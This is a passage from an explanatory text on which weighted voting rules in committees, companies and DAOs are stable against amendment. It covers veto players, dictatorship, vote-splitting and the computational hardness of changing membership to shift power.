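The remedy is to set a higher quota for changing the rule than for ordinary decisions. In this example, the committee could keep a quota of two for ordinary decisions if changing that quota took three votes. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions with unanimity for amendments is always self-stable. Simple majority with a two-thirds requirement for amendments, a common combination, is not always self-stable.

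### Which weightings last

Unequal votes give members more ways to change the rule, because a winning coalition can also redistribute the votes. Few weighted rules are self-stable, and Azrieli and Kim suggest this may explain why societies tend to make it harder to change a voting rule than to make a decision under it.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, asks which weighted rules would last whatever the members believed about future proposals, as long as they all believed the same thing. If indifferent members vote against change, the answer is exactly those rules whose minimal winning coalitions have no more than two members. Azrieli and Kim arrived at the same class with different assumptions. There are only three forms, apart from any dummies:

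- One member decides alone, as in rule C.
- One member has a veto and needs the support of any one of its partners. If there is only one partner, both must agree.
- Any two of three members can decide, as in rule D.

These rules last because two members who can win together already get their way whenever they agree. When they disagree, one has to lose, so a new rule can help one only at the other's expense. The same isn't true of larger coalitions. Suppose three members must all agree to pass a proposal, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Each then gets its way 62.5% of the time. Under simple majority each would get its way 75% of the time, so all three would vote to switch.

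### Testing rules A and C

Suppose the shareholders in rule A want to get their way as often as possible, and each will vote on future proposals as if by tossing a coin. Under rule A, the large shareholder gets its way 93.75% of the time and each small one 56.25%. If everyone had one vote, each would get its way 68.75% of the time. The four small shareholders would gain from this change and have the four votes they need to make it, so rule A isn't self-stable.

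Equal votes wouldn't last either. Any three shareholders could vote to exclude the other two and decide by majority among themselves. Those three would then get their way 75% of the time and the other two 50%. The company would end up with a rule like D, but with a second dummy. A small shareholder who foresees this should still vote to leave rule A, because if every group of three is equally likely to take over, the shareholder can expect to get its way 65% of the time, compared with 56.25% under rule A.

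Rule C passes easily. The dictator always gets its way and can't do better, and nobody else's vote matters.

Rule A is the most efficient rule when the shareholders' stakes match their shares, but they could still vote to replace it. A vote on the rule doesn't reflect how much each shareholder cares about the change, though payments between them could. With the stakes from the earlier example, the large shareholder would lose 1.5 from a move to equal votes, and each small one would gain 0.25. The large shareholder could pay all four small ones enough to keep rule A, and needs to win over only one.

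The company could also protect rule A by requiring five votes to change it. The four small shareholders couldn't change it without the large one, and no other rule would make both the large shareholder and a small one better off than they are now. But Gafni doubts that a separate quota for amendments offers much protection, because whoever controls ordinary votes on budgets, appointments and emergencies can make the higher rule ineffective. Such two-level rules are also uncommon in the DAOs that motivate Gafni's work.

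The result would be different if the shareholders only wanted the company to make the right decision. If the large shareholder is the good judge from the earlier example, rule A is already the most accurate rule, so nobody would want to replace it.

Gafni also considers members who want both good decisions and a share of the benefits of power. In an earlier version of this model, a ruling group decides by majority and divides those benefits equally among its members. Power ends up with one or two people if members care only about the benefits, while everyone keeps a vote if they care only about good decisions. If they care about both, several group sizes can be stable. For example, when members are right 60% of the time and give the benefits a weight of 60%, a committee of 217 and a single dictator are both stable, and which one emerges depends on the group's initial size. Gafni concludes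 that a DAO is more likely to become centralised if its existing funds are large compared with its expected income.

### When members care about power itself

Members may not know enough about future proposals to estimate how often they will get their way. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) assumes instead that they want power, as most power indices measure it. It also makes rules easier to replace, because a change needs only the support of a minimal winning coalition in which at least one member gains and none loses, whereas Barberà and Jackson require every supporter to gain.

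Under these assumptions, every stable rule has a veto player. Rule D therefore fails, although it passed Gafni's test. Two of its three equal members could agree to exclude the third and require both their votes for any decision. Each of the two would still get its way 75% of the time, but its power index would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Rule C passes again, and so does any rule with a single minimal winning coalition, including unanimity.

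A constitution that uses simple majority for ordinary laws and two-thirds for amendments is also unstable in this model, because nobody has a veto over amendments. Yet many such constitutions have lasted for decades. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* argues that political parties explain this. A disciplined party with more than a third of the seats can block any amendment, so in practice it is a veto player.

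Whether a voting rule lasts also depends on how indifferent members vote. Gafni shows that if each vote is an independent, fair coin toss and indifferent members may vote for change, only a dictatorship is sure to last. Under rule D, for example, two of the three equal members could replace the third with the dummy without making themselves worse off.

Voting rules that use chance can combine stability with equality. Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*, proves that only one rule treats all members equally and all options equally, meets two other basic democratic conditions and would always be kept if it were used to choose the voting rule. This rule picks one member at random, with equal chances, to decide alone. If each member of a five-member committee votes independently and is equally likely to back either of two options, a member gets its way 60% of the time under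 this rule, compared with 68.75% under simple majority.

### Changing the committee to shift power

Anyone who controls the rules, such as the company's founder, might try to shift power by changing the quota, admitting or removing members, or encouraging members to merge or split. Members can do some of this themselves. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies members who divide their votes among several names, a tactic that is almost impossible to detect in an anonymous online organisation.

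Suppose the large shareholder in rule A registers two of its votes under one name and the third under another. Its combined Shapley–Shubik index falls from 60% to 47% if the quota is four, but rises from 20% to 33% if the quota is seven and everyone must consent. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a member's power on either the Shapley–Shubik or the Penrose–Banzhaf index, but can reduce that power by a much larger factor in a large committee.

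The increase is worth having only if the company shares out money according to the index, because two names that always vote together influence decisions exactly as much as one name with the same votes. Buying another member's votes, by contrast, can change who wins. If the large shareholder takes over one small shareholder, the company moves from rule A to rule C, and the large shareholder's index rises to 100%, although the two had only 70% between them. Taking over another member always helps on the Shapley–Shubik index, but on the Penrose–Banzhaf index it can do harm, and taking over a small member can be more useful than taking over a large one.

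Finding the best change can be extremely difficult in a large committee. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a member can gain by splitting, although a computer can do it efficiently if the weights are moderate whole numbers. Choosing which members to admit or remove is harder still. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) proves that choosing additions is complete for a class called NP^PP, and *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) proves the same for removals when power is measured by the Penrose–Banzhaf index. In these problems, there may be a vast number of possible changes to search, and checking even one means counting a vast number of coalitions. A company with five shareholders gets little protection from this difficulty because its founder can check every possibility by hand.

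The founder's larger problem is that the members may change the rule again. Suppose the founder raises the quota in rule A to five, so that the large shareholder has a veto and a chief executive can no longer gain by sending shareholders different letters. If each shareholder is equally likely to vote for or against any future proposal, independently of the others, the large shareholder gets its way 84.4% of the time and each small one 59.4%. But the large shareholder and two small ones have the five votes needed to replace this rule with one that passes a proposal when the large shareholder and at least one of those two support it. The large shareholder would then get its way 87.5% of the time and each of the two small ones 62.5%, while the other two shareholders would become dummies.

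The new rule is one of the few that last. It would still protect the company from the executive's private letters, because the large shareholder keeps its veto. But if the founder chose a quota of five to protect the engineers' bonus, the change could defeat that purpose. Suppose the large shareholder would cancel at a 10% fall in sales and its two partners at 20% and 30%. Under the new rule, the company would cancel at 20% instead of 30%.

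Requiring six votes to change the rule wouldn't prevent this kind of exclusion. The large shareholder and three small ones could drop the fourth and adopt the equivalent of rule B, which would also raise their chances to 87.5% and 62.5% respectively. Requiring all seven votes would block both changes, since the shareholders who stood to lose their influence could refuse.
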